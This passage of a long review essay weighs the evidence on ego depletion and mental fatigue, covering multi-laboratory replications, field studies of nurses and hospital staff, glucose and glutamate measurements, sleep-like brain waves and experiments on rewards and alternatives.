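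Baumeister says the 2025 result means that "the case should be settled". He thinks the effect is among the two or three largest that any multi-laboratory project in social psychology has found, and that ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in the field. He cites hundreds of successful experiments from different laboratories, some preregistered, and evidence from outside the laboratory. He says hardly any of the failed experiments count, because the researchers did not deplete anyone and so never tested the theory.

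It is reasonable to require that a test of depletion first deplete people, but it is hard to tell when it has. Vohs and colleagues checked mainly by asking people how difficult and effortful the first task had been, and people rated the hard task clearly higher than the easy one. By that measure, the study was a fair test that failed to find the effect. But the hard task tired people only slightly more than the easy one did (d = 0.24), so if tiredness is the right measure, Baumeister has a point that the task depleted people too little. The same standard should then apply to the studies that found the effect. Many of them also used tasks of a few minutes, and if such tasks hardly deplete anyone, it is puzzling that the effects were so large.

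In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht, who discloses that he has worked with Dang, finds the new result about as convincing as results in psychology get, but he disagrees about what it vindicates. He says the founders of the theory wanted depletion to be something special, a quick drain on a resource for self-control, and so ignored a century of research on fatigue. They could have learned from that research that they needed to tire people for hours instead of minutes, and that tired people are mostly unwilling rather than unable to make an effort. He thinks an experiment that needs 30 to 40 minutes of intense work to show an effect is an experiment on ordinary mental fatigue.

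He also argues that the new result does not validate the old ones. There are now more than 1,000 studies of ego depletion, on topics including prejudice, impulse buying and decision-making, and most used short first tasks. Researchers would have to retest each finding with longer tasks and about 320 participants per experiment.

Baumeister and Inzlicht disagree less than their tone suggests. Baumeister now writes that "ego depletion is a kind of fatigue", and that shortening the first task makes people less depleted. Roland Imhoff, who ran one of the sites in the 2021 project, describes himself in its author notes as a firm believer in the experience of ego depletion, "although it may just be fatigue or exhaustion". His own site found slightly fewer errors after the hard task. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether the earlier literature can be trusted, and Inzlicht has the better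 case there. A large effect after 40 minutes does not make it more likely that the large effects reported after five minutes were real, and the projects that tested short tasks properly found almost no effect.

Calling the effect fatigue does not explain it, however. Inzlicht thinks fatigue is motivational, but the experiment shows only that performance fell.

### Tired staff in hospitals

Laboratory tasks last minutes and have little at stake, so both sides also cite evidence from workplaces. Hengchen Dai and her colleagues analysed three years of hand-washing data from 4,157 caregivers in 35 US hospitals, according to Relias Media's *Hand-Washing Compliance Declines at the End of Hospital Workers’ Shift*. Staff washed their hands on about 43% of required occasions in the first hour of work and 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour shift, as summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at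 work and time off from work* (2015). The decline was larger during more intense shifts.

Much of the other field evidence concerns *decision fatigue*, the idea that making many decisions wears people down and makes later decisions worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* lists several well-known findings. Doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. Israeli parole boards gave more favourable decisions early in the day and again after lunch. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many forecasts.

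In such studies, other things besides fatigue usually change during the day. Patients who come in the evening may be sicker than those who come in the morning, and difficult cases may have been scheduled late. Researchers also have a lot of freedom to decide afterwards what counts as a sign of fatigue. For example, they might also have counted it as fatigue if tired doctors had prescribed fewer antibiotics.

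Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to avoid both problems. They studied 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who assess each caller and rate how urgently the person needs to see someone. The researchers used a pilot study to work out their tests, then registered the tests before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls. They predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, as a precaution, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

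The main comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for six and a half hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been working for little more than half an hour and had taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue, more or less at random, and the nurses generally worked both shifts. Any difference in their ratings should therefore have come from the work they had already done.

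Working longer had hardly any effect on the nurses' ratings. In 9,648 calls, nurses who had worked longer gave urgency ratings higher by a d of 0.05 [−0.002, 0.102], and they were not detectably more likely to choose their usual rating. A smaller comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, showed slight differences opposite to what fatigue would predict. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

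In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. A researcher who used time of day as a measure of fatigue could have reached the opposite conclusion and reported this rise as decision fatigue. Andersson and colleagues think it more likely reflects who calls at those hours and which clinics are open.

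This is the best-designed of the field studies, and it casts doubt on those that infer fatigue from time alone, perhaps including the hand-washing study. The nurses may still have been tired, since nobody asked them. They had about five minutes between calls, a structured system to guide their questions, and work they could not easily skip. Tired people may keep up the most important part of their job and neglect other parts, and repeated hand-washing is easy to skip. If so, both results could be correct, and a study of ratings alone would miss the change.

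### Why a real after-effect does not settle the cause

The hand-washing figures also illustrate the more general difficulty that different causes can produce the same decline in performance. People in the twelfth hour of a shift can still wash their hands. They may do it less often because they are saving what is left of a limited resource, because washing has come to seem more trouble than it is worth, or because they are already thinking about going home.

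The 2025 experiment has the same limitation. Dang and colleagues had already said that their 2021 result could come from a depleted resource or from reduced motivation, and a larger effect does not settle which. The importance of the first task's length does not settle it either, because each account can explain it. A resource theorist should expect a short task to do little harm because it uses up little of the resource. On the combined account, fatigue also builds up as the work goes on. On the opportunity-cost account, 40 minutes of looking away from flashes leaves plenty of time for the task's value to fall and for the participant to think of better things to do.

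The result is somewhat harder to explain on the opportunity-cost account than on the others, because switching to a new task should bring relief if the new task is worth doing. A defender can reply that a Go/No-go task brings little relief, since the participant has only exchanged one tedious button-pressing task for another, and the other things she could be doing are as attractive as before. The result is not a problem for the replay version, on which she still needs a rest after switching tasks.

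Vohs and colleagues asked participants whether they still cared about doing well, because Inzlicht and Schmeichel's theory predicts that motivation falls after self-control and the strength model does not. The answers were almost the same, averaging 5.25 out of 7 in the hard-task group and 5.14 in the other group. This would have supported the strength model if the hard-task group had also performed worse, but it had not, so there was no fall in performance for either theory to explain.

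## Whether hard thinking uses up or builds up anything in the brain

All three accounts can explain why people do worse after 40 minutes of hard work, so researchers have also looked for a cause in the brain itself. A substance that changes during hard thinking could be a fuel that runs down, like a car's petrol, or a waste product that builds up until the brain works badly, like soot in an exhaust filter. Its level could also just be a record of how much work the brain has done, like the number on an odometer, in which case reversing the change would not help.

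The opportunity-cost account doesn't require hard thinking to use up or build up anything in the brain, but it is compatible with some changes of this kind. If the brain estimates the value of doing something else, that estimate must have a physical basis, which might be a chemical. A physical change therefore counts against the account only if it makes thinking harder or endangers the brain regardless of what the alternatives are worth.

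### Glucose

Glucose was the obvious candidate for the resource that mental effort uses up. In *Self-control relies on glucose as a limited energy source* (2007), Gailliot, Baumeister and others had people do the Stroop task, suppress thoughts, or control their emotions or attention. They also studied social situations that take self-control, such as coping with thoughts of death or stifling prejudice while talking to someone of another race.

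Baumeister's own laboratories could not reliably reproduce the reported drop in blood glucose. Together with the reported benefit of a sugary drink, that drop would be good evidence for a fuel that runs down. Scientific American's *Why Thinking Hard Wears You Out* reports that later work also failed to reproduce the early results on sugary drinks, and Wiehler says the studies taken together show "on average, no effect". Low glucose could still go with poor self-control, since people can have low blood sugar for reasons other than hard thinking, such as a missed lunch.

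When sugar does help, its taste may be making the brain expect food rather than the sugar serving as fuel, since people recovered after only rinsing their mouths with glucose. Beliefs also seem to matter. Job et al. (2013), in *Beliefs about willpower determine the impact of glucose on self-control*, distinguished people who think that strenuous mental activity uses up their energy from people who think that exerting self-control can even activate willpower. If a lack of fuel were the whole problem, these beliefs should not matter.

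Glucose is easy to include in the opportunity-cost account. When blood sugar is low, finding food is worth more, so a hungry person gives up more by staying at her desk. She might then lose patience with her work even if the work had used no extra glucose.

### The small cost of a demanding task

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for about 20% of its energy use at rest. In *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) estimate that the brain uses only 5% more energy during goal-directed thinking than at rest.

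Suppose the woman doing multiplication uses 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest. Her brain uses 320 of those, or about 67 over five hours. An extra 5% is a little over 3 kilocalories, less than the 4 in a gram of sugar.

Hard thinking raises the whole body's energy use by about 1%, according to Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025) in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*. They also report that professional chess players in a laboratory did not use significantly more energy during a match than while sitting and resting, despite the popular claim that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. Players may well lose weight at tournaments, but stress is a more likely cause than thinking.

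The increase is small because the brain is never idle. It uses about 80% of its energy to maintain its baseline state, as Otto and colleagues note, and much of this keeps neurons ready to fire. When someone starts a task, the regions involved use more energy, but others that are active during rest use less. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka estimate that a task raises energy use in a particular region by at most 50%. In the few studies of the whole brain's glucose use, the results range from no significant effect to an increase of about 10%.

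These figures make it hard to believe that thinking drains the brain's general fuel supply, but a shortage in one region is more plausible. Jamadar and colleagues describe the brain's own energy stores as extremely small compared with its needs, so each region depends on a continuous supply from the blood. Christie and Schrater suggest that the limited reserve is glycogen. So small a reserve could run down quickly, but the brain might seldom draw on it, because blood vessels deliver more glucose where the brain needs it.

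Some animal research supports the idea that brains economise. Otto and colleagues describe experiments in which removing a limit on energy production in the memory circuits of flies and mice improved the animals' long-term memory. The limit apparently keeps performance below what the circuits could achieve, even when food is plentiful. This seems to fit the conservation version of the resource account, but a limit that is always in place doesn't explain why the fifth hour of arithmetic is worse than the first.

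Energy use also doesn't seem to rise and fall with fatigue. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that energy use is typically highest when people are learning a completely new skill and can drop to baseline after training. The woman has known how to multiply since school, so five hours of it should take little extra energy, but it still tires her.

### Glutamate over a working day

Hard thinking could deplete glutamate, the substance that Pessiglione's group suspects, or cause it to build up. Neurons need glutamate inside the cell and release it to signal to each other. Too much outside the cell disrupts those signals, can set off bursts of activity and, in severe cases, kills neurons. Neighbouring cells normally clear it away and convert much of it into a related substance, glutamine. If hard thinking released glutamate faster than these cells could clear it, neurons might have too little inside,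 too much outside, or both.

Wiehler and colleagues looked for this in their daylong experiment, in which only the hard-task group shifted towards choosing smaller rewards that took less waiting or effort. That group's pupils also dilated less and less during these choices, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants were putting less effort into deciding.

Participants worked in a scanner during the first, third and last of the day's five sessions. The researchers measured glutamate in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps exert control, and in the primary visual cortex. The letters stimulated the visual cortex all day in both groups, so a change caused by use alone should have appeared there too.

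They used *magnetic resonance spectroscopy*. In a strong magnetic field, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms respond to radio waves at a frequency that depends slightly on the molecule they belong to. The scanner records a spectrum with peaks for different molecules, and the size of a peak shows roughly how much of that molecule is present. Researchers usually report the amount relative to a molecule whose level they expect to stay constant, such as creatine. A variant of the method measures how freely the molecules move. Cell membranes restrict their movement, so molecules usually travel faster outside cells than inside.

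By the last session, the hard-task group had more prefrontal glutamate than the easy-task group (p = .03 relative to creatine), and the visual cortex showed no such difference. The prefrontal difference came mainly from a fall in the easy-task group, which the researchers had not expected. Glutamate had not clearly risen in the hard-task group.

The movement of the molecules did change as predicted. Glutamate and glutamine, which this measurement could not separate, moved more freely in the prefrontal cortex of the hard-task group as the day went on, but not in the easy-task group or in the visual cortex. People with a larger increase in this movement shifted more towards the low-cost options (r = .43, p = .039). The corresponding correlation for the amount of glutamate was weaker and not significant (r = .30, p = .24).

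Wiehler and colleagues explain the unexpected fall by supposing that everyone started the day with a high level, perhaps because lying in an unfamiliar scanner and following new instructions already takes control. Their model of what happened next is roughly

change in glutamate = amount added by exerting control − a fixed share of the glutamate present

Suppose the brain clears 10% of its glutamate each hour, and that hard work adds 10 units an hour and easy work adds 6. If both groups start with 100 units, the hard-task group gains 10 and loses 10 each hour, so it stays at 100. The easy-task group gains 6 and at first loses 10, so it falls towards 60. If both groups start at 60 instead, the easy-task group stays there and the hard-task group climbs towards 100. The same process can therefore lower glutamate in the easy-task group or raise it in the hard-task group, depending on the level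 in the morning.

The fall is therefore compatible with a build-up, but a measurement before the first task, which the researchers did not take, would have been more convincing. The amounts of glutamate also fit a high starting level in the morning, as in the first example, while the movement data look more like the second example. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that their results are only correlational.

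### Inside the cells or outside

Spectroscopy has trouble showing whether glutamate is inside or outside cells. The scan added together all the signals from a volume of about 40 cubic centimetres, the size of a golf ball, so the total could remain the same if glutamate left the cells but stayed nearby. Measuring movement was supposed to solve this problem, but faster movement could also mean that glutamate had left the small packets in which neurons store it without leaving the neuron, or that the proportions of glutamate and glutamine had changed.

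Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, calculated how high the glutamate concentration outside the cells would have to be if the build-up occurred there. Brain tissue contains about 10,000 micromoles of glutamate per litre, nearly all of it inside cells. The two groups differed by about 10%, or 1,000 micromoles per litre. The fluid outside the cells fills only about a fifth of the cortex, so if the whole difference were in that fluid, the concentration there would be five times the difference, or 5,000 micromoles per litre. The normal concentration is about 3. A few tens of micromoles per litre kill neurons within minutes, so the participants' prefrontal cortex would have had around a hundred times the concentration lethal to neurons for hours.

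Even if every synapse released its glutamate at the same moment, the amount the scanner detects would rise by only about 0.15%, far too little to notice. Möller concludes that neither the difference in glutamate nor its freer movement can come from outside the cells.

He does not rule out a smaller build-up. If the concentration outside the cells doubled from 3 to 6 micromoles, the average over the tissue would rise by 0.6 on a total of 10,000, or 0.006%. The scanner could detect only a build-up large enough to be fatal. The spectroscopy is therefore not evidence for the hypothesis, though the hypothesis may still be true.

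Möller thinks the glutamate inside the cells may reflect their metabolism. Glutamate is closely linked to the reactions that release energy from glucose, and it tends to rise when a brain region works hard for a while. The easy task may have become routine during the day, reducing the demand on the prefrontal cortex and letting glutamate fall, while the hard task never became routine. Glutamate would then be a measure of how hard the region is working at the time, rather than a waste product that builds up.

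Wiehler and colleagues had anticipated the possibility that glutamate simply follows prefrontal activity. In their group's earlier experiment, that activity fell over the day among people doing hard tasks, so on that account glutamate should have fallen too. But that experiment used different participants, and the fall in activity may not be typical. *Mental fatigue and brain activation* (2026), a review of nine scanning studies with 235 people, found that fatigue was repeatedly associated with higher prefrontal activity.

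Möller also mentions that feeding people or giving them glucose can raise glutamate in the brain, so stress hormones might have raised it too by changing blood sugar. This seems less likely, since participants rated their stress as steady throughout the day.

Newspapers and magazines mostly presented the experiment as evidence that mental work produces toxic waste. Pessiglione said in TIME's *Thinking Too Hard Really Can Make You Tired, Scientists Say* (2022) that mental work causes a real change, the "accumulation of noxious substances". Wiehler was more cautious in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Does a Long Day of Thinking Tire You Out?*, saying that "we're still far from the point" of showing that hard mental work causes a toxic build-up. Möller even thinks it still plausible that control does the opposite and exhausts some metabolic resource. The best-known physical evidence for the combined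 account could therefore turn out to support a form of the resource account.

### Later measurements

The closest follow-up is a University of Liège project described in *Characterization of glutamatergic changes associated with mental fatigue* (Read, Lamalle and colleagues, 2025). The researchers plan to scan 50 healthy adults with a stronger magnet during either a fast, difficult memory task or a slow, easy one. They predict that glutamate and glutamine will rise faster during the hard task and partly fall during rest. They expect the increase that remains after rest to match the "unrecoverable" fatigue in the combined account's models. Read's *Beyond the BOLD signal* still presented this as a study design in November 2025. The repeated scans should show whether glutamate rises, but a stronger magnet will not overcome Möller's objection about where the glutamate is.

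Shorter experiments have had mixed results. *Functional MRS uncovers age-related alterations in cerebral lactate dynamics during emotional–cognitive engagement* reports scans of a frontal region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, in 34 people. Lactate, which cells produce when they break down glucose, rose by about 20% at the most intense point of the task and returned towards its starting level during recovery. Glutamate and glutamine did not change detectably. Lactate fell too quickly to be a good explanation for tiredness that lasts all evening.

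Lee, Lin and colleagues, in *Task‐Related Neurotransmitter Dynamics in the Visual Cortex*, report preliminary evidence that glutamate and glutamine change in the visual cortex while people watch for a signal, and that these changes may be related to how well they perform. If so, such changes are not limited to the regions that exercise control. Wiehler and colleagues had found no difference in the visual cortex.

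Other by-products of firing might matter more than glutamate. Monai (2026), in *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, proposes that the brain gradually loses its ability to regulate the fluid around its cells, especially its concentrations of potassium, calcium and magnesium. Neurons release potassium when they fire, and a moderate amount seems to help the brain work. When a mouse starts to walk, potassium in its cortex rises before the first step, and a rise of that size makes neurons respond more strongly. Monai found no study that directly tested the proposal during ordinary sustained thinking.

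### A signal to stop, or a reason to stop

If glutamate, or something linked to it, does build up, Wiehler and colleagues think the brain would somehow detect this and use its control regions less, to keep the substance within safe limits. They do not know how the brain would detect it, or why control regions should accumulate more of it than the visual cortex. If they are right, fatigue would be a warning about the state of the brain, and the value of doing something else would affect only whether a person acted on that warning.

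A defender of the opportunity-cost account could accept that glutamate builds up but reject this interpretation. Perhaps glutamate signals the brain to switch tasks without doing any harm. But the value of an alternative can change in a moment. The telephone call about the match immediately gives the man more reason to leave his tax return, while the glutamate that has built up over hours in his prefrontal cortex should be the same after the call as before it. At most, the glutamate level could reflect how long he has kept those regions from other uses. That would fit the replay version better, because the experience waiting to be replayed could also build up as he works.

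A drug that stopped the brain from detecting the build-up might show whether the build-up does harm or only serves as a signal. If it does harm, a woman who had been multiplying numbers since the morning would willingly continue on the drug but make more and more mistakes, much as a painkiller lets someone walk without pain on a sprained ankle that is still weak. If it only serves as a signal, she should multiply as well as she did in the morning. A drug that cleared the substance away would be less informative, because it should relieve her in either case.

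The same test would work for other substances suspected of causing mental fatigue. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Why is your brain so tired?* quotes a list that includes lactate, adenosine and amyloid beta, the protein fragment in Holroyd's waste proposal. Amyloid beta might contribute to fatigue by interfering with glutamate clearance. According to the quoted passage, researchers are not sure which of these substances cause fatigue and which are only markers of it.

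### Sleep-like activity in people who are awake

Tired neurons may also change how they fire. In deep sleep, large groups of neurons repeatedly stop firing together and then start again, which produces slow waves in recordings from the scalp. Similar waves appear in awake people, in small brain areas that they have been using for a long time. Recordings from animals indicate that the neurons there briefly stop firing, as in sleep. In people who stay awake too long, the frontal areas that exercise control are among the first to show these waves.

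Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, suspected that sleep-like activity in the frontal brain might explain ego depletion, and that most experiments had been too short to produce it. They gave 447 adults about 45 minutes of tasks. One group did tasks that required self-control and decisions, while the other did similar tasks that did not. Everyone then played several games for real money, each only once and anonymously. The researchers recorded brain activity in 44 participants.

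In those 44 people, slow brain waves of one to four cycles a second increased more at the front of the head after the self-control tasks than after the other tasks. The difference was greatest in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in self-control, and in part of the right temporal lobe.

The groups also behaved differently in the Hawk and Dove game, where two players each choose between cooperating peacefully and trying to seize the resources. Among the 44 participants whose brain activity the researchers recorded, 86% of the comparison group chose peace, against 41% of those who had exerted self-control. People whose frontal slow waves had increased more were more likely to play aggressively, although this evidence was weaker (p = .04). The other 403 participants also played more aggressively after exerting self-control.

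In another game, players could contribute to a common pot and punish each other. In the larger sample, people who had exerted self-control were less likely to punish those who failed to contribute and more likely to punish another player at random, though they did not punish more overall. The tasks did not detectably change how much people contributed, how they divided money, or what offers they made and accepted.

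Reported fatigue, sleepiness and mood did not differ between the groups, which resembles the gap between choices and ratings in the daylong experiment. Performance on a Go/No-go task did not differ either. This is surprising, because Dang and colleagues found that 30 to 40 minutes of hard work impaired performance on such a task, and a sample of 403 should probably have been large enough to detect an effect of that size. Ordali and colleagues suggest that their participants had not practised the task and were still improving at it, which may have hidden any effect of fatigue.

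Slow waves may be how neurons respond when a stock has run down or a by-product has built up, but they are neither of these themselves, and they do not show what has changed. The experiment also did not show that the waves caused the aggression. It had no group doing equally demanding work of another kind, so the researchers could not entirely rule out that any hard thinking would have had the same effect.

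Use alone may be enough to tire part of the brain. In *Neural fatigue by passive induction*, researchers repeatedly exposed people to visual stimuli and concluded that overwork can fatigue specific networks even when it is passive. This complicates the contrast between arithmetic and seeing that all three accounts start from. Ordinary vision may avoid fatigue partly because the scene keeps changing, so no small group of neurons does the same work for hours.

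If neurons briefly fall silent, a tired person is less able to concentrate, which the opportunity-cost account denies. The replay version of that account might explain the silence. Rats replay their routes mainly when they stand still or sleep, so a small area that enters a sleep-like state might be starting replay while the rest of the brain keeps working. But slow waves alone do not show that replay is happening, and the neurons may be silent for repair instead. Researchers could test these explanations by offering tired people much higher pay and seeing whether the waves decrease. The brain could postpone replay for a better-paid task, but higher pay would not remove a need for repair, even if it roused people enough to mask the waves for a while.

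## Whether fatigue follows rewards and alternatives

Suppose the woman multiplying numbers is in her fifth hour when someone offers to double her pay, or a friend invites her to the beach. The multiplication is as hard as before, but the theories differ on how tired she should then feel, so researchers can test them without measuring anything in her brain. They can also pay her well to work through her fatigue and then give her another task she didn't expect.

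| | Simple resource account | Conservation version | Opportunity-cost account | Combined account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her pay rises | No help once too little of the stock is left | She works better until too little is left | She works better and feels less tired | She works better but feels as tired |
| A better alternative appears | No change in what she can do or how tired she feels | She may stop, but feels no more tired | She works worse and feels more tired | She may stop, but feels no more tired |
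| She works on for high pay, then gets a surprise task | She does worse than someone who did less | She does worse than someone who held back | She does as well as anyone, if the new task is worth doing | She does worse, unless the new task pays enough |

In the first two rows, the last three accounts largely agree on performance and choices, which are all that most experiments measure. The entries for the opportunity-cost account also assume that fatigue reflects the balance between the task and the alternative. If fatigue instead depends only on the alternative and on how much control the task takes up, higher pay should improve her work without making her feel much fresher, and the second row becomes the important one.

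### Paying tired people

Muraven and Slessareva (2003), in *Mechanisms of Self-Control Failure*, gave students different reasons to keep trying after a short first task. In the first experiment, 43 students spent five minutes either trying not to think about a white bear or memorising words, then worked on two impossible tracing puzzles. Some heard that the research might lead to treatments for Alzheimer's disease. Among students who had suppressed thoughts of the bear, those who heard this kept trying for 31.2 minutes on average, compared with 20.5 minutes for those who didn't. Students who had memorised words and heard about Alzheimer's lasted 27.1 minutes.

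In the second experiment, 82 students talked about their ideal day, half of them without saying "um" or "er", and then practised a frustrating game in which they tilted a maze to steer a ball. Students who had restricted their speech practised for 341 seconds if they believed practice might help and 165 seconds if they believed it would hardly matter. Those who had spoken freely practised for 315 and 242 seconds, respectively.

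In the third experiment, 97 students watched a comedy routine, half of them with a straight face, and then drank as much as they liked of a soft drink made with either sugar or vinegar. They earned either 1 cent or 25 cents an ounce. Students who had kept a straight face drank more than twice as much of the vinegar version at the higher rate than at the lower one. Pay made no clear difference to how much they drank of the sweet version, which takes no self-control to swallow.

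If these results are right, the students had not run out of the resource, but they may have been conserving it, willing to use some toward a cure for Alzheimer's but none on a pointless puzzle. The combined account fits equally well, since 25 cents may be enough to justify effort that has become more demanding, when 1 cent is not.

The experiments look weak by current standards. They had about 11 to 20 students per condition, and several comparisons were of borderline significance. Muraven and Slessareva report the difference between 20.5 and 31.2 minutes as significant, but a two-sided test on their figures gives a p of about .06. In the vinegar experiment, the main predicted contrast fell short of significance (p < .08), and students who had not kept a straight face unexpectedly drank slightly less for 25 cents than for 1 cent.

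A larger problem is that the first tasks lasted only a few minutes. The multi-laboratory projects have since found that this much self-control has almost no effect on later performance. There was therefore hardly any deficit for pay to remove, and these experiments may show only that people try harder when they have a reason to.

Longer sessions make a better test. In *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement* (2015), Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues had people work for two hours. As people tired, their performance, pupil size and P3 (an electrical brain response to task-relevant events) all fell. All three rose again when the researchers increased the rewards. After a later experiment, Hopstaken's group concluded in *Shifts in attention during mental fatigue* (2016) that tired people process a task less efficiently because of a trade-off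 between costs and rewards, not because they have used up a finite supply of mental energy.

Recovery with reward isn't enough to establish that conclusion, because the conservation version also predicts it, especially if people know that the session is nearly over and they have little left to save for.

Another two-hour experiment had the opposite result. Otto, Zijlstra and Goebel (2018) describe it in *Feeling the force*. Gergelyfi and others (2015) had people solve Sudoku puzzles, with short tests of fatigue and motivation in between. Performance fell as fatigue rose, but neither was related to changes in motivation, and changing the reward did not reduce the decline. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* cites four papers in which incentives improved tired people's performance and this one, in which they did not. Three of the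 four are by Hopstaken's group, so the four are not fully independent evidence.

The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Extra money can make someone pay attention to letters she had been half ignoring, but it may not help her see the next step in a Sudoku if she is already trying as hard as she can. If so, the Sudoku players had lost some ability as well as some willingness, which is consistent with both the resource account and the weakened-circuits model. Under the combined account, the explanation would have to be that the rewards were too small.

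### Paying people and then testing them again

There is only thin evidence for the conservation version's riskier prediction, that working for a reward makes people worse at a surprise task afterwards. Graham's exercisers gained nothing by holding back. The supporting results, from Muraven's group and from the experiment on people in positions of power, come from the same literature of short tasks and modest samples as the vinegar experiment. The large replication projects all ended after the second task, so they never tested the prediction.

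A better experiment could begin with the 30 to 40 minutes of hard work that impaired performance in the 2025 project. Half the participants would then do a second task for high pay and half for low pay, and everyone would get a surprise third task. People who have just earned a lot may find ordinary pay disappointing and try less hard, which would look like a deeper deficit. Offering everyone very high pay for the third task would reduce this problem. It would also help to separate the conservation version, under which pay should eventually stop restoring performance, from the combined account, under which enough pay should always restore it.

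The reason for doing the first task may matter too. *Attentional and motivational mechanisms of self control* cites a 2006 experiment by Arlen Moller, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, in which people whose motivation for the first task was more autonomous kept up their self-control on the second. This fits Hockey's view that people tire most when they pursue goals they did not choose. If self-control draws on a limited resource, the first task should deplete it by the same amount whatever the motivation. But a resource theorist could reasonably argue that work people want to do takes less self-control to begin with.

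### Harder goals and beliefs about willpower

A goal can make a task more worth doing even when no money is offered. In *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers* (2025), the psychologist Matthew Robison describes three experiments on a dull task. Every one to three seconds, an X appeared in one of four boxes, and participants reported which one as quickly as they could. In the first experiment, which lasted 26 minutes, half of the 108 students had the goal of answering within 400 milliseconds throughout. The goal reduced the number of very slow responses, but it did not make the fastest ones faster or change how often people said they were distracted.

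In the second experiment, with 112 new participants, the goal became harder during the session, from 450 milliseconds to 400 and then 350. People with these goals did not slow down over the session, and their minds wandered less. A third experiment repeated the second in person, with the same result.

Making the task more demanding prevented the usual decline, which the simple resource account does not easily explain. Robison concludes that mental fatigue is largely psychological. However, the large improvement in speed he reports, 45 milliseconds, comes from comparing people with rising goals in the second experiment to people with a fixed goal in the first, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments. Steady reaction times also do not prove that people were fresh, since they may have been working harder to keep up, and half an hour is short compared with a working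 day. A surprise task afterwards would have shown whether the goals had prevented fatigue or postponed it.

Beliefs may matter too. In 2010, Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported that a demanding first task impaired people who thought willpower was limited but not those who thought it was unlimited. Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel (2012) mention a related finding that people who merely believed they had taken caffeine responded less aggressively after depletion. Medical Xpress (2012) lists willpower beliefs, incentives, mood and feedback among the influences that led Inzlicht and Schmeichel to doubt the limited-resource account.

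Beliefs can change how freely people use a limited resource, even though they can't replenish it. People who think their willpower is unlimited see no reason to save it, which would also explain why they lost their advantage after four depleting tasks.

Even so, the original claim is about who is immune to the effect of a few minutes of self-control. If the average effect is close to zero, a difference between two groups is harder to detect than the effect itself, and small experiments are a poor way to find it. It also matters whether experimenters measured the beliefs or changed them, because people who tire easily have good reason to think willpower is limited, and their belief may be a result of their fatigue rather than its cause.

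The opportunity-cost account can accommodate beliefs in another way. *The Role of Subjective Expectations for Exhaustion and Recovery* proposes that whether an activity leaves people feeling exhausted or restored depends partly on which they expect, with perceived opportunity costs as the signal. An evening of chess would then be more tiring for someone who regards it as work than for someone who regards it as play.

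### When time is worth more

Nathaniel Daw, who helped develop the replay model, and the psychologist Ross Otto tested a different part of the opportunity-cost account. People rarely know the value of their best alternative, but they could estimate what their time is worth from their recent rewards. When rewards have been plentiful, spending time on careful thought means giving up more, so people should put in less mental effort. Otto and Daw report in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort* (2019) that people did put in less effort when recent rewards had been higher.

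Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history*, repeated the experiment with 68 people, with both of the original researchers involved. A blue or green circle appeared on the left or right of a screen, and participants pressed one of two buttons depending on its colour. In a quarter of trials the circle was on the opposite side from the correct button, so they had to override the urge to press the nearer one. They usually had half a second to respond. Before each trial they saw how many points a correct answer would earn, from 1 to 100.

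The researchers estimated each person's recent earnings per second with a running average:

new estimate = w × old estimate + (1 − w) × reward ÷ seconds since the last update

Here w is 0.9969 raised to the power of the number of seconds elapsed. Suppose someone has been earning about 15 points a second and then wins 100 points after three seconds, a rate of about 33 points a second. Her estimate rises only to about 15.2. A reward loses half its weight in just under four minutes, so the estimate reflects the reward rate over the last several minutes.

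When the estimate was high, people made more mistakes only on the trials that required control, and their speed did not change. The effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation in the estimate reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 11%. This effect was clearly significant with the weighting from the original experiment (p = .003) and just missed significance with a weighting fitted to the new data (p = .055).

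But participants were no more accurate for 100 points than for 1, and their recent accuracy predicted mistakes much better than their recent earnings did. The better they had been doing, the more mistakes they made next. The same happened in 120 earlier trials without rewards. Spronkers and colleagues suggest that people track how well they are performing rather than what their time is worth, and perhaps ease off when they are doing well.

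Some of this pattern could be an artefact. If someone gets 90 of 100 answers right, including 48 of the first 50, she must have got 42 of the last 50, even if her effort never changed. An analysis that adjusts for each person's overall accuracy can make this look like reduced effort, particularly in a short series, and the estimated effect was larger in the 120 unrewarded trials. Estimates of the effect of recent earnings would have the same bias, since wrong answers earned nothing. Either way, the experiment now gives the opportunity-cost account little support. It also measured mistakes over 20 minutes, not fatigue.

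### A more attractive alternative

Other researchers have varied the alternative. Dora, van Hooff and colleagues (2020), in *Labor/leisure decisions in their natural context*, had 112 students do the 2-back for about 40 minutes with their own phones beside them. The students could stop and use their phones whenever they liked without lengthening the session. Each trial paid 0.8 cents in some blocks and 0.2 cents in others. In half the blocks, the students put their phones in airplane mode, which was meant to make them less attractive.

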